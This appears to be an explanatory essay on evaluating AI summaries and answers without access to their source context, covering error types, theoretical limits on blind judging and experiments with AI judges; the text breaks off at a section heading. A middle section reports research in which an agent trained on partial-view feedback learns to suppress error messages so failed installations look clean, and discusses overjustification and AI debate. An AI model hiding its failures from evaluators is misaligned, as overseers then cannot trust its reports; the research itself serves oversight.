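# Judging an AI tool's output without seeing the context it was given

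## An output, a hidden context and an evaluator

Many AI tools turn one text into another: they summarise interviews, draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, condense case files and answer questions from a set of documents. The person who relies on the result, or the program that checks it, often has only the result. The interview may be confidential, the case file may be too long to read, or the software may never send the documents to the checking program. The person or program then has to judge whether the output is sound without seeing what it came from.

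One case shows why it is difficult to judge an output without its context. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 texts that six language models had written from supplied documents, and hired annotators to mark every passage that conflicted with the documents or went beyond them. One user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system looked up three passages and replied that they gave no way to determine the cost. The annotators marked this answer as contradicting the passages.

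Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, later gave only the answer to an AI judge, a language model instructed to look for errors. In three runs the judge found nothing wrong. When they added the three passages, the same judge flagged the answer, because the first passage put a second-floor addition at 100 to 300 dollars per square foot, and possibly as much as 400 to 500. The answer was fluent and suitably cautious, and it was wrong only because the passages, which the judge did not have in the first three runs, contained prices.

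The passages and the user's question form the context of that answer. Context means everything the tool received and its output had to respect, including source documents, records, instructions and the results of other tools it called. An evaluator is the person or program that judges whether the output is sound. A blind evaluator sees only the output, while an informed evaluator also sees the context. An informed evaluator's verdict is the full-information baseline, and the value of a blind evaluation depends on how closely it matches that baseline. In the second-floor case, the annotators supplied the baseline, and the blind judge failed to match it all three times.

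An evaluator may be missing only part of the context. For example, an evaluator may see the user's question but not the retrieved documents, or see both but not the standing instructions that the tool's operator wrote. The baseline against which a blind evaluator is compared is also a human or machine judgement. Two annotators who saw the context labelled each RAGTruth response independently, and they agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the exact passages at fault. It would be unreasonable to expect a blind evaluator to agree with informed readers more often than those readers agree with one another.

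### Faithful and true

The annotators checked whether the answer represented its three passages correctly, not whether it was right about building costs. An output is faithful if it represents its context correctly, even if the context is false.

An output can be true and still unfaithful to its context. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but that date appears nowhere in the article, so the model had supplied it from its training. The opposite case is easy to produce on purpose. Kumar and colleagues gave two AI models a plausible wrong answer to a question and presented it as the relevant knowledge. A model that repeats that answer is faithful to its context but wrong.

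Researchers disagree about whether it is an error to add a true detail that the source doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are correct and improve the summary. Niu and colleagues count any unsupported detail as an error, such as the name of a local officer whom the documents never mention, because models often get such details wrong. They tagged additions that may be true separately so that other researchers can exclude them.

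An evaluator without the context can still use general knowledge or the web to check whether an output is true, but not whether it is faithful to the context. Checking for truth may still help on public matters. In the 2020 study, more than 90% of the additions were also factually wrong, so a fact-checker could have caught many of them without opening the article (the models were far weaker than today's). But public sources don't contain a patient's account of last Tuesday's symptoms, so an evaluator couldn't check a summary of it this way.

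### Kinds of mischaracterisation

A mischaracterisation is a statement, an emphasis or an omission that gives a wrong picture of the context. Published schemes classify such errors differently, and *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of model errors, has eleven categories. Five kinds matter most to a reader without the context: contradiction, invention, omission, shifted emphasis and lost qualification. Such a reader can detect them only where the text conflicts with itself or with something the reader already knows.

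The plainest kind of error is a contradiction of the context. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. A reader who remembers the approval will notice, but most contradictions concern facts that nobody would know without the context. One RAGTruth answer recommended weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for the best ultrasound pictures, but the source gave that range for 3D scans in general and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. Both ranges look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the source. In a summary of a conversation, the only error may be in who said what. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, calls this speaker misattribution. *HAD* separates contradiction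 of the input from contradiction within the output, and a blind evaluator can reliably look for only the second.

Invention, or adding material that is not in the context, is the more common fault in several counts. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) attributed 95% of the faithfulness errors in AI summaries of whole books to unfounded additions and 5% to distortions of what the book contained. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, tools that draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. Two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone calls, presenting what the patient reported as what the doctor found. A reader who knows the consultation was by telephone can see the error, because nobody can examine a patient's abdomen that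 way, but the same lines would look routine in the note of an in-person visit.

An omission is usually hard to see from the output alone. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can lack the decision, quantity or condition on which the meaning depended even if the source supports every sentence in it. Omissions are also common, and Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI clinical notes in which they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Occasionally a reader can detect an omission because the missing fact appears elsewhere in the output. About a third of the facts in the notes that Fox and colleagues mapped appeared in more than one place. In one of their test notes, a critical finding is missing from the examination section but still appears further down, in the doctor's impression. An attentive reader could notice the mismatch, although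 none of the AI judges in the study did.

Every summary leaves things out, so even an informed evaluator has to judge which facts matter. Evaluators can disagree about this. When two AI models graded the importance of the same clinical details, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another pair of models, using a written grading guide, reached 0.66.

Emphasis can mislead even when each sentence is defensible. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used care notes on 617 older people in London, made a second version of each that changed only the person's gender, and had AI models summarise both. Google's Gemma model summarised one pair of notes as describing an 84-year-old man with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and an 84-year-old woman who was independent despite her limitations.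 Either summary would seem acceptable on its own, and the difference appears only when the two are compared. Invented details explain little of the difference, since Rickman found just 18 invented medical terms across all the summaries. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between genders on the same notes.

A slant is sometimes visible in the wording. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined news summaries from 27 models for framing, the selective emphasis that shapes how a reader interprets events, and often found more of it than in summaries by people. But a frame in a summary may come from the article, so someone has to compare the two texts to learn whether the tool introduced it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) made this comparison for a set of models that are all now old, and found that most of them changed the framing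 of their source in 14.5% to 16% of cases.

The last kind, lost qualification, turns a limited or tentative statement into a general or certain one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts behind them and looked for three shifts: from a specific group of patients to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation. In one trial, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them. The summary omitted the doses, the comparison and the period, and added a claim of safety. People make the same mistake. In clinicians' notes, Fox and colleagues found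 "i think you've got a little contusion" recorded as a definite diagnosis.

A sweeping sentence in a summary might put a reader who hasn't seen the original on guard, but it is weak evidence that the summary is unfaithful. Of the 200 original abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 108 already contained a broad conclusion, so a broad sentence in a summary may be accurate to its source.

### Why evaluators lack the context

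Evaluators work blind for several reasons, often more than one at a time.

- Privacy. WhatsApp summarises unread messages by a method that, according to WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with private message summaries*, lets neither WhatsApp nor its owner Meta see the messages or the summary; confidentiality likewise keeps outsiders from the transcripts behind AI summaries of asylum interviews.
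- Commercial or state secrecy. A company might circulate an AI digest of its merger papers, or a ministry one of an intelligence report, among people who may not read the original.
- Length and the cost of reading. Care records often span decades, as Rickman notes, and staff cannot practically go through all of them.
- Records that someone deleted or never kept. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes servers that process messages without storing any.
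- Pipelines that do not pass the context on. Kumar and colleagues observe that the standard templates for AI judges have no place for the tool's standing instructions or the other tools it called, though checks built for summarisation do usually include the source document.

The missing record can also be the AI's output. Draft One, an Axon product, writes police reports from the audio of body-worn cameras, and the officer then edits and exports the text. The digital rights group EFF found that it is often impossible to tell afterwards which parts the AI wrote. The tool saves no drafts, according to beSpacific's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. An auditor might therefore have the full audio but not know which text to compare with it.

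Some of these obstacles are much easier to overcome than others. A developer can repair a pipeline in an afternoon, and an evaluator who only lacks time to read everything can read a sample. Privacy and secrecy exclude most evaluators, but there is usually someone who can lawfully see the context. Nobody can examine a record that has been deleted.

### Measuring what an evaluator catches

Suppose careful readers who have the context check 100 summaries and find 20 faulty and 80 sound. Four evaluators then judge the same summaries. The counts are invented.

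| Evaluator | Faulty summaries flagged (of 20) | Sound summaries flagged (of 80) | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind evaluator | 12 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Informed evaluator | 18 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Recall is the share of real errors that an evaluator finds. The blind evaluator finds 12 of 20, so its recall is 0.60. A false positive is a correct passage, or in this table a sound summary, that an evaluator reports as an error. The blind evaluator produces 40 of them. Recall alone is a poor guide, because an evaluator that flags everything has perfect recall. The share of correct verdicts is also misleading, because it can favor an evaluator that flags too little. The evaluator that flags nothing judges 80 of the 100 summaries correctly, while the blind evaluator judges only 52 correctly.

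Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, avoids both problems. For the blind evaluator it is (12/20 + 40/80) / 2, or 0.55. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and so does any evaluator that always returns the same verdict. Balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of the flags are correct, which matters to whoever has to act on them. When faults are rare, even a modest false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. In the table, only 12 of the blind evaluator's 52 flags point to a real fault.

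All of these figures depend on someone having used the context to determine which summaries were faulty. An evaluator that cannot see the context therefore cannot calculate its own recall, though it can count the summaries it flags.

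## What theory says can be judged from an output alone

The reply that the cost of a second floor could not be determined would have been sound if the passages had contained no prices. An evaluator that cannot see the passages must give the reply the same verdict whether or not they contain prices, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Kumar and colleagues generalize this to the condition that an adequate evaluator can distinguish any two contexts in which the same output deserves different verdicts.

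### The limit on blind accuracy

How much accuracy an evaluator loses by not seeing the context depends on how often each kind of context lies behind the output. As an invented example, suppose a tool gives the second-floor reply 100 times, and the passages contain no price in 70 cases and a price in the other 30. A blind evaluator is right 70 times if it always approves the reply, 30 times if it always rejects it, and somewhere between on average if it alternates or tosses a coin, so it can't expect to be right more than 70 times.

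For any single output, then, the best chance of a correct verdict is whichever is larger, the probability that the output is sound or the probability that it is unsound. Averaging over everything the tool writes gives the limit:

best blind accuracy = E[ max( P(sound | output), P(unsound | output) ) ]

Here E is the average over outputs, weighted by how often the tool produces each. If the second-floor reply makes up 90% of the tool's outputs, and the other 10% contradict themselves and so are unsound whatever the passages contain, the limit is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73. An informed evaluator who makes no mistakes scores 1, but a blind evaluator could do so only if each output were sound in every context it could have come from, or unsound in every one.

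The formula assumes that the evaluator must give a verdict. An evaluator that may answer "cannot tell" will make fewer mistakes, but it leaves the doubtful outputs for someone else to check.

Information theory gives the same limit in another form, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(A; B) and measured in bits, is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. A blind evaluator works out its verdict from the output alone, so the verdict has no connection with soundness except through the output. In that situation

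I(soundness; verdict) ≤ I(soundness; output)

Further processing of the output can't add information about its soundness, and it can lose some. A weak evaluator may get closer to the limit with a longer chain of reasoning, a second model that reviews the first one's verdict, or a vote among ten copies of the judge, but none of these can raise the limit.

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) makes a similar point without probabilities. If an observer of a machine with four states, a, b, c and d, stops distinguishing a from b, and c from d, the observer can simplify the description further only by merging all four states. Further merging cannot restore the distinction between a and b.

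The theory doesn't establish how high the limit is for a real task. Calculating it requires knowing how often each output comes from a context that makes it unsound, which takes informed evaluation to find out. Kumar and colleagues invoke the inequality but estimate no information quantities. They describe the similar scores of their three blind judges as a plateau over a narrow range, not as proof of a bound.

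### What the evaluator's own knowledge adds

The inequality applies only when the evaluator has no other source of information about the context. Real evaluators usually have some, because they know things about the world, the tool and the kind of material it handles. The probabilities in the formula then depend on both the output and this knowledge. Extra knowledge can't lower the best possible accuracy, since an ideal evaluator could ignore it, and it raises that accuracy only if it changes some verdicts.

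An evaluator might know, for example, that web pages about home additions nearly always quote prices. It might therefore put the chance that the second-floor reply is unsound at 80% and flag it. That verdict would be right for the answer in RAGTruth but wrong whenever a search returned three pages without prices, and the evaluator could not tell which had happened. Kumar and colleagues describe a judge's world knowledge as a second channel, though a partial and unreliable one.

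Knowledge of the tool can instead help an evaluator judge its average quality. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an evaluator who knows exactly how an AI system behaves and reasons about it perfectly. This evaluator could rate the system correctly without observing anything it did, by calculating its average performance. They call the case unrealistic, but a weaker version of it is common. Someone who knows from earlier informed checks that a tool gets one summary in ten wrong has a fair idea of the tool's quality, but still doesn't know which of its next summaries will be wrong.

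A second output written from the same context can also carry information about it, and some statistical checks depend on this.

### What polish takes away

Readers without the context often rely on the writing. Careless prose can be a useful clue to careless work, as long as the two go together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, and clumsy wording appears in 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. If a model that writes better cuts the 60% to 12% but leaves the errors in place, clumsy wording becomes almost as common in sound summaries as in faulty ones.

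| | Clumsy and faulty | Clumsy and sound | Chance that a clumsy summary is faulty | Chance that a smooth summary is faulty | Balanced accuracy of flagging the clumsy ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polish | 60 | 90 | 40% | 4.7% | 0.75 |
| After polish | 12 | 90 | 11.8% | 9.8% | 0.51 |

Before the change, a clumsy summary is about eight times as likely to be faulty as a smooth one. Afterwards the two are nearly equally likely to be faulty, so clumsiness is almost no help in deciding which summaries to check against the source. A reader who has time for 150 checks and starts with the clumsy summaries finds 60 of the 100 faults before the change, but only about 17 after it. Choosing 150 summaries at random would find 15.

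This loss doesn't show up in the accuracy formula. Even before polish, a clumsy summary is more likely to be sound than faulty, so the most accurate evaluator approves everything and is right 90% of the time, both before and after polish. Polish does change the value of a flag. Before polish, flagging the clumsy summaries is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. After polish, the ratio has to exceed 7.5, and at 9.2 flagging the smooth summaries is worthwhile too.

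By the data-processing inequality, polishing an output without seeing the context or changing the content can remove information about soundness but can't add any. In this example, the wording carried about 0.09 bits of that information before polishing and 0.0003 bits after, while an evaluator would need 0.47 bits to identify every faulty summary. A better model may make fewer mistakes as well as write more smoothly, but a reader who can't see the context would still have little evidence for finding the mistakes that remain.

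### Training on the verdicts of a blind evaluator

The tool in these examples doesn't adapt to the evaluator, but many tools do, because developers train language models on people's judgements of their outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Lang and colleagues ask what this training produces when the people judging see only part of what the system did.

In one mathematical model, an AI system passes through a sequence of states, and each sequence has a true value to the person judging it. The person sees only observations of the states, forms a belief about which states produced them, and prefers the sequence with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training does not account for the information the person is missing. With unlimited comparisons, and if each state always produces the same observation, it favours the system whose work looks most valuable to the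 person.

Lang and colleagues measure two errors that the person can make. The overestimation error is the amount by which a sequence looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. They then compare the system that training favours with the one that is truly best, and define two failures:

- Deceptive inflation: the system looks better than the truly best one, and the person overestimates it by more on average.
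- Overjustification: the system is worse than the truly best one, and the person underestimates it by less on average. It has given up real value to make a good impression.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week. Spending fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. If the student instead spends the whole hour proving how much work they did, the supervisor is better informed, but the project suffers because no time is left for planning.

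The paper's main theorem is that if the best-looking system is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. How good a system looks, minus how good it is, equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The best-looking system looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it. It must therefore have higher average overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower average underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

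In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves nothing in it. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure. Stopping there carries no penalty, a visible failure carries a penalty of 5 points, and a hidden failure carries a penalty of 5 + r, where r reflects how much the evaluator dislikes concealment.

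If the evaluator assigns probability p to a silent log hiding a failure, it estimates an expected loss of p(5 + r) for that log. This is less than the 5 points lost for an open failure whenever p is below 5/(5 + r), and training then teaches the agent to hide its errors. With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who suspected a cover-up behind half of all silent logs would still reward cover-ups. In a simulation with that level of suspicion, the agent did learn to hide its errors.

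Greater suspicion causes a different problem, overjustification. In another run, the evaluator's suspicion was 0.9 and the installation had a 10% chance of success, so it was best to stop after the drivers. The agent tried the installation anyway, with full logging, because a silent log would have looked like concealment.

Training can sometimes correct for what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues prove that a designer who knows exactly how the evaluator forms beliefs can work out the true values from the feedback, up to a constant and an "ambiguity", a set of differences in value that would never change the evaluator's answers. Training that used this knowledge found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though they attribute one of these to luck. It failed in the case where suspicion was one half. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent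 suppressed error messages, so no feedback can reveal how much the evaluator objects to suppression when nothing went wrong. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Patrick Forré looked for ways to rely less on an exact account of the evaluator's beliefs, and suggested using the internal representations of AI models to approximate them.

A summarising tool is in some ways a harder case than the one in the theorem. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world and not directly on what the system reports, but a summariser writes the text that the evaluator reads. The theorem also concerns what training would favour in the limit, so experiments are needed to find out whether real training misleads real people.

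### What an informed sender reveals

Economists have studied a related problem since the early 1980s. A sender who knows the facts, such as a seller, reports on them to a receiver who doesn't, such as a buyer. How much the receiver can learn depends largely on whether anyone can check the report.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), analysed messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. In their standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to estimate it correctly, and the sender wants the estimate to exceed the truth by a fixed amount, b. The receiver can't trust an exact report, because the sender would always add a little, but a rough report can be credible. When b is 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "below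 0.3" and "above 0.3", which the receiver reads as 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose number is 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, halfway between the two, so senders with lower numbers prefer the first message and senders with higher numbers prefer the second. The sender can report the number exactly when b is 0, but no message carries information once b reaches 0.25.

For a blind evaluator, most of what an AI tool writes about its context is cheap talk in the game-theory sense. How far to believe it depends on what the tool's training rewarded. In cheap-talk models, b measures how far the sender's interests differ from the receiver's. Rewarding accuracy against the source is comparable to a small b, and rewarding the approval of people who never saw the source is comparable to a larger one. A larger b would be a reason to trust the broad content of an output more than its fine detail. The analogy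 is loose, since many of a language model's errors are mistakes that serve no purpose.

An output alone is much easier to judge if the sender can keep quiet but can't lie. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that silence can then be as informative as speech. Suppose ten sellers own goods worth 1 to 10 dollars, each can prove the value at no cost, and buyers offer silent sellers the average value of the silent group. If everyone is silent, the offer is 5.50 dollars, so the sellers with goods worth 6 or more prove it. The average of the rest is now 3 dollars, so the sellers with goods worth 4 and 5 prove it too. This continues until only the 1-dollar seller has no reason to speak, so buyers can safely assume that a silent seller has the least valuable goods.

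This argument depends on conditions that rarely hold for omissions in an AI summary. The receiver must be able to verify what the sender discloses, and a blind evaluator can't. The sender must also be able to disclose all its good news, but a summary has limited space and has to leave out most of the context, including a good deal that is favourable. Finally, the sender must have a reason to reveal good news and must expect silence to count against it. If a tool drops a test result by mistake, the omission isn't strategic, and the missing result may be good or bad.

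The receiver must also know that the sender has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the chain of disclosures can stop before every sender discloses if the receiver is unsure of this, as a blind evaluator nearly always is. Suppose 5% of patient records mention a drug allergy, and a tool that writes notes from the records leaves the allergy out one time in ten. Out of 1,000 notes, 5 omit an allergy that was in the record, and 950 have no allergy to report. Only about 0.5% of the notes that don't mention an allergy have left one out, so an evaluator who treated silence as a sign of an omission would be wrong almost every time.

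A fixed template helps a little. If every note must have an allergy field, an empty field shows that the tool skipped the question. A false "none" contradicts the record, so someone with the record can find it by looking up one item, but the blind evaluator still can't tell it from a true one.

Another remedy is to add a second informed party with opposing interests. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model two AI debaters who both know all the facts and take turns revealing them to a judge, who can verify one fact per debate. Each debater can point out the other's lies for the judge to test and penalise, so neither has an incentive to lie and the analysis considers only true statements. A debater can still mislead by omission, but the opponent can supply what was left out. If the answer depends on at most N facts and each debater has N turns, either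 one can reveal everything relevant alone, and the correct answer wins. With fewer turns than decisive facts, the correct answer is not guaranteed to win. The result also assumes that the judge starts with correct probabilities, updates them without error and can check at least one fact, so the judge doesn't rely on the debaters' statements alone.

### Evaluators as regulators

Kumar and colleagues derive their account of the blind judge from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms control themselves. In their account, a judge is a regulator if someone acts on its reports. A regulator is a mechanism that keeps some quantity within bounds.

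Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, distinguish regulators that react to an error from regulators that react to its cause. For example, a centre in a cow's brain generates more heat only after the blood has cooled. The cow's skin also senses cold air directly, so if someone blows ice-cold air past the animal, its brain temperature rises without falling first. Control by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, while control by cause can in principle be perfect.

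Kumar and colleagues use this scheme to classify a judge as error-controlled if it sees only the output. That classification is, if anything, too generous, because such a judge often can't sense the error. The cow's heat centre can sense its error, a fall in temperature. The error in an unfaithful summary lies in how the summary relates to its context, which the judge doesn't see.

The 1970 paper is better known for the theorem in its title. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimising their entropy. Suppose a regulator's actions in one state of the system sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting towards the outcome that is already more common would make outcomes more predictable, so an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator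 can drop all but one. It then follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well, but call those unnecessarily complex.

Kumar and colleagues apply this to judging, arguing that a good judge must contain a rule that separates contexts that call for different verdicts. They also cite an objection from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), who argue in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby proved only that a regulator of this kind behaves deterministically. Its rule could assign the same action to every state, which Richens and colleagues don't accept as meaningful evidence of a model. A judge that approved every output would also behave deterministically. Kumar and colleagues themselves note that predictable outcomes need not be good. Virgo,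 Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original proof doesn't establish what its title claims. They prove instead that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as holding beliefs about its environment, though those beliefs may be trivial.

The objection is right about the theorem, but the case against blind evaluation doesn't depend on the theorem. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the 1970 proof assumes a regulator that sees the system's state perfectly, which a blind evaluator does not. When a regulator has incomplete information and tries to get the best expected result, its best action depends only on how probable each state is given what it has seen. For a blind evaluator, this means choosing the verdict that is more probable given the output, which is the rule behind the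 accuracy formula.

Numerical predictions based on the cybernetic framing also did poorly. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Four of these predictions used information-theoretic quantities to predict results for individual items. They needed rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.30 to pass, but the measured values were between -0.10 and 0.02. The broad contrast between blind and informed judges did hold, and Kumar and colleagues say that their findings rest on the measurements and not on Ashby.

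The two-context argument implies that an evaluator may need far less than the whole context, because it doesn't need to distinguish contexts that lead to the same verdict on every output. For example, the one sentence with the prices would have been enough to reject the second-floor reply.

### Records that can settle a question

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) set a standard for the oversight of AI agents that Kumar and colleagues say their study tries to meet. Janssen asks when a record of an agent's actions is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether protected data left a controlled system. The record is enough if some procedure could work out the correct answer from it alone. If the same record is compatible with both answers, no procedure can, and the blind evaluator is limited for the same reason.

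The criterion, which Janssen calls evidentiary adequacy, is that the record must classify events in the terms of the question and contain the relation on which the answer depends. Suppose one AI agent in a company reads confidential documents about a merger, and another sends messages to the trading desk. Both are allowed to do so. A log of actions and times shows that both happened, but not whether anything from the documents reached the traders. To settle that, the record must identify the documents as confidential and the desk as a forbidden destination for their contents, and must trace what the messages were derived from. Protecting the log against undetected changes would not supply this information.

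For a clinical note, the comparable question is whether a sentence comes from something said in the consultation. A link from the sentence to a passage in the recording might show this, but a log entry that the tool drafted the note at 10:14 can't. Janssen lists several processes to which the criterion can't be applied unless someone builds in a way to record them. One is summarisation that destroys provenance, the trail from a statement back to its source.

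Janssen claims only that the two parts are necessary. A record can contain both and still be incomplete, wrongly classified or made in bad faith, so a link to the source is of little use until someone follows it. The criterion also excludes properties of many outputs taken together, such as fairness, so it does not cover the gender difference that Rickman found in care summaries. Janssen also notes that Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to supervisors who can affect what happens next, not to someone who only grades finished work.

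Janssen has published a plan for testing the criterion but no results. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one with a plain action log, one with a log that also traces where information came from, and one with a record that adds the legal classifications. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the panel with the legal classifications on questions about how events are related, Janssen would regard the criterion as false or trivial for that setting.

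## Experiments with AI judges shown or denied the source

Several research groups have run experiments like the one Janssen plans, but with AI judges instead of panels of experts. They keep the judge and the output the same and change what the judge can read. Kumar and colleagues, whose study supplied the second-floor example, did this on seven public datasets.

### The same judge with two views

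In most of these experiments, a judge read each output twice, once blind and once with the context added to its prompt. Both times it had the same instructions and a list of the kinds of error to look for. Existing labels from human annotators or a checking program served as the full-information baseline. How much the blind judge saw depended on the dataset.

| Dataset | Outputs to judge | The blind judge saw | The informed judge also saw |
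|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers and other texts written from documents | The output (in a separate run, also the question) | The documents |
| FRANK | News summaries | The summary | The article |
| LLM-AggreFact | Single claims from 11 collections | The claim | The source document |
| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue replies and summaries | The output, with any question or earlier dialogue | The supporting knowledge or document |
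| WMT-MQM | Translations | The translation | The original sentence |
| IFEval | Responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a length limit | The response and a list of constraint types | The instruction |
| GSM8K | Solutions to arithmetic problems | The solution | The problem |

GSM8K appears only in a later experiment on feedback. In that experiment the blind judge saw the IFEval responses without the list of constraint types.

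Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, did most of the judging. It judged each output three times. When it described errors in its own words, a complaint from any of the three runs counted, a rule that raises both recall and false positives. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeated some of the comparisons. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini for the same amount of text, so the comparison also tests whether a more expensive judge can make up for a missing source.

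### What the source added

LLM-AggreFact gives the cleanest comparison, because the judge only has to decide whether a document supports a claim, and its answer can be checked against human labels. On 1,100 claims, the three judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document helped in all eleven collections, and the share of supported claims wrongly judged unsupported fell from 43% to 15%. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy differed by at most 0.022, about a tenth of the gain from providing it.

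On RAGTruth, the judges had to quote the faulty text, and Kumar and colleagues measured how far the quotations overlapped with the passages that annotators had marked. The score, F1, combines recall with precision (the share of flagged text that is actually faulty) and runs from 0 to 1. The best blind judge, Opus, scored 0.217. With the documents, Opus scored 0.476 and Gemini, a mid-tier model, scored 0.336. Giving the blind judges the user's question too changed their scores by less than 0.02. Even the informed judges were far from matching the annotators. In answers that contained no errors, they flagged between 25% and 57% of the text, compared with 73% to 80% for the blind judges.

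The number of additional errors that the source helps a judge find is less certain. In a larger RAGTruth sample of 400 answers with 562 marked errors, a small language model decided whether each of Gemini's complaints identified a marked error. By that count, Gemini found 366 errors blind and 514 informed. A rule that instead credited any complaint whose quotation overlapped a marked error put blind recall at 95% and informed recall at 92%. The overlap rule favours a judge that quotes most of the answer, because such a judge can get credit for quoting a faulty sentence while complaining about something else in it. But the model that matched complaints to errors may also be biased, and Kumar and colleagues could not say by how much. They base their main claim on results that need no matching, such as those from LLM-AggreFact.

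In FRANK's news summaries, seeing the article mainly helped the judge avoid flagging correct sentences. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With it, the judge flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones, so balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769. These figures depend on the matching model, but an earlier run scored by quotation overlap showed a similar rise, from 0.59 to 0.79.

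Kumar and colleagues also gave the blind judge a self-contradiction detector for the 400 RAGTruth answers. False positives fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but recall fell from 0.648 to 0.299. Most of the errors contradicted the documents but not the rest of the answer, so a consistency check missed them.

The benefit of seeing the source also varied with the kind of error. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues coded 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence for each was outside the output. Seeing the source raised the judge's recall by an average of 0.21 when all the evidence was outside the output, but lowered it by 0.10 when all the evidence was in the output. For example, seeing the instruction raised the share of violated IFEval constraints that the judge found from 0.375 to 0.779. In translations from English into German and Russian, however, seeing the original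 sentence lowered recall by 7 and 11 points. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the original drew the judge's attention to differences in meaning and away from faults in the language.

Kumar and colleagues also built an informed evaluator from an entailment model, a small program that estimates whether a statement follows from a text, instead of a large language model. They linked its results into a graph of claims and evidence. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this evaluator found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for informed Gemini, and produced a quarter fewer false positives. But it treated paraphrase as unsupported, and it flagged 92% of the correct summaries in HaluEval.

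Access to the source brings a similar gain on medical questions. *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false medical content from language models, compared detectors that were given the relevant knowledge with detectors that were not. With the knowledge, the average F1 of the general-purpose models rose from 0.533 to 0.784, and every model tested improved.

### When the source makes little difference

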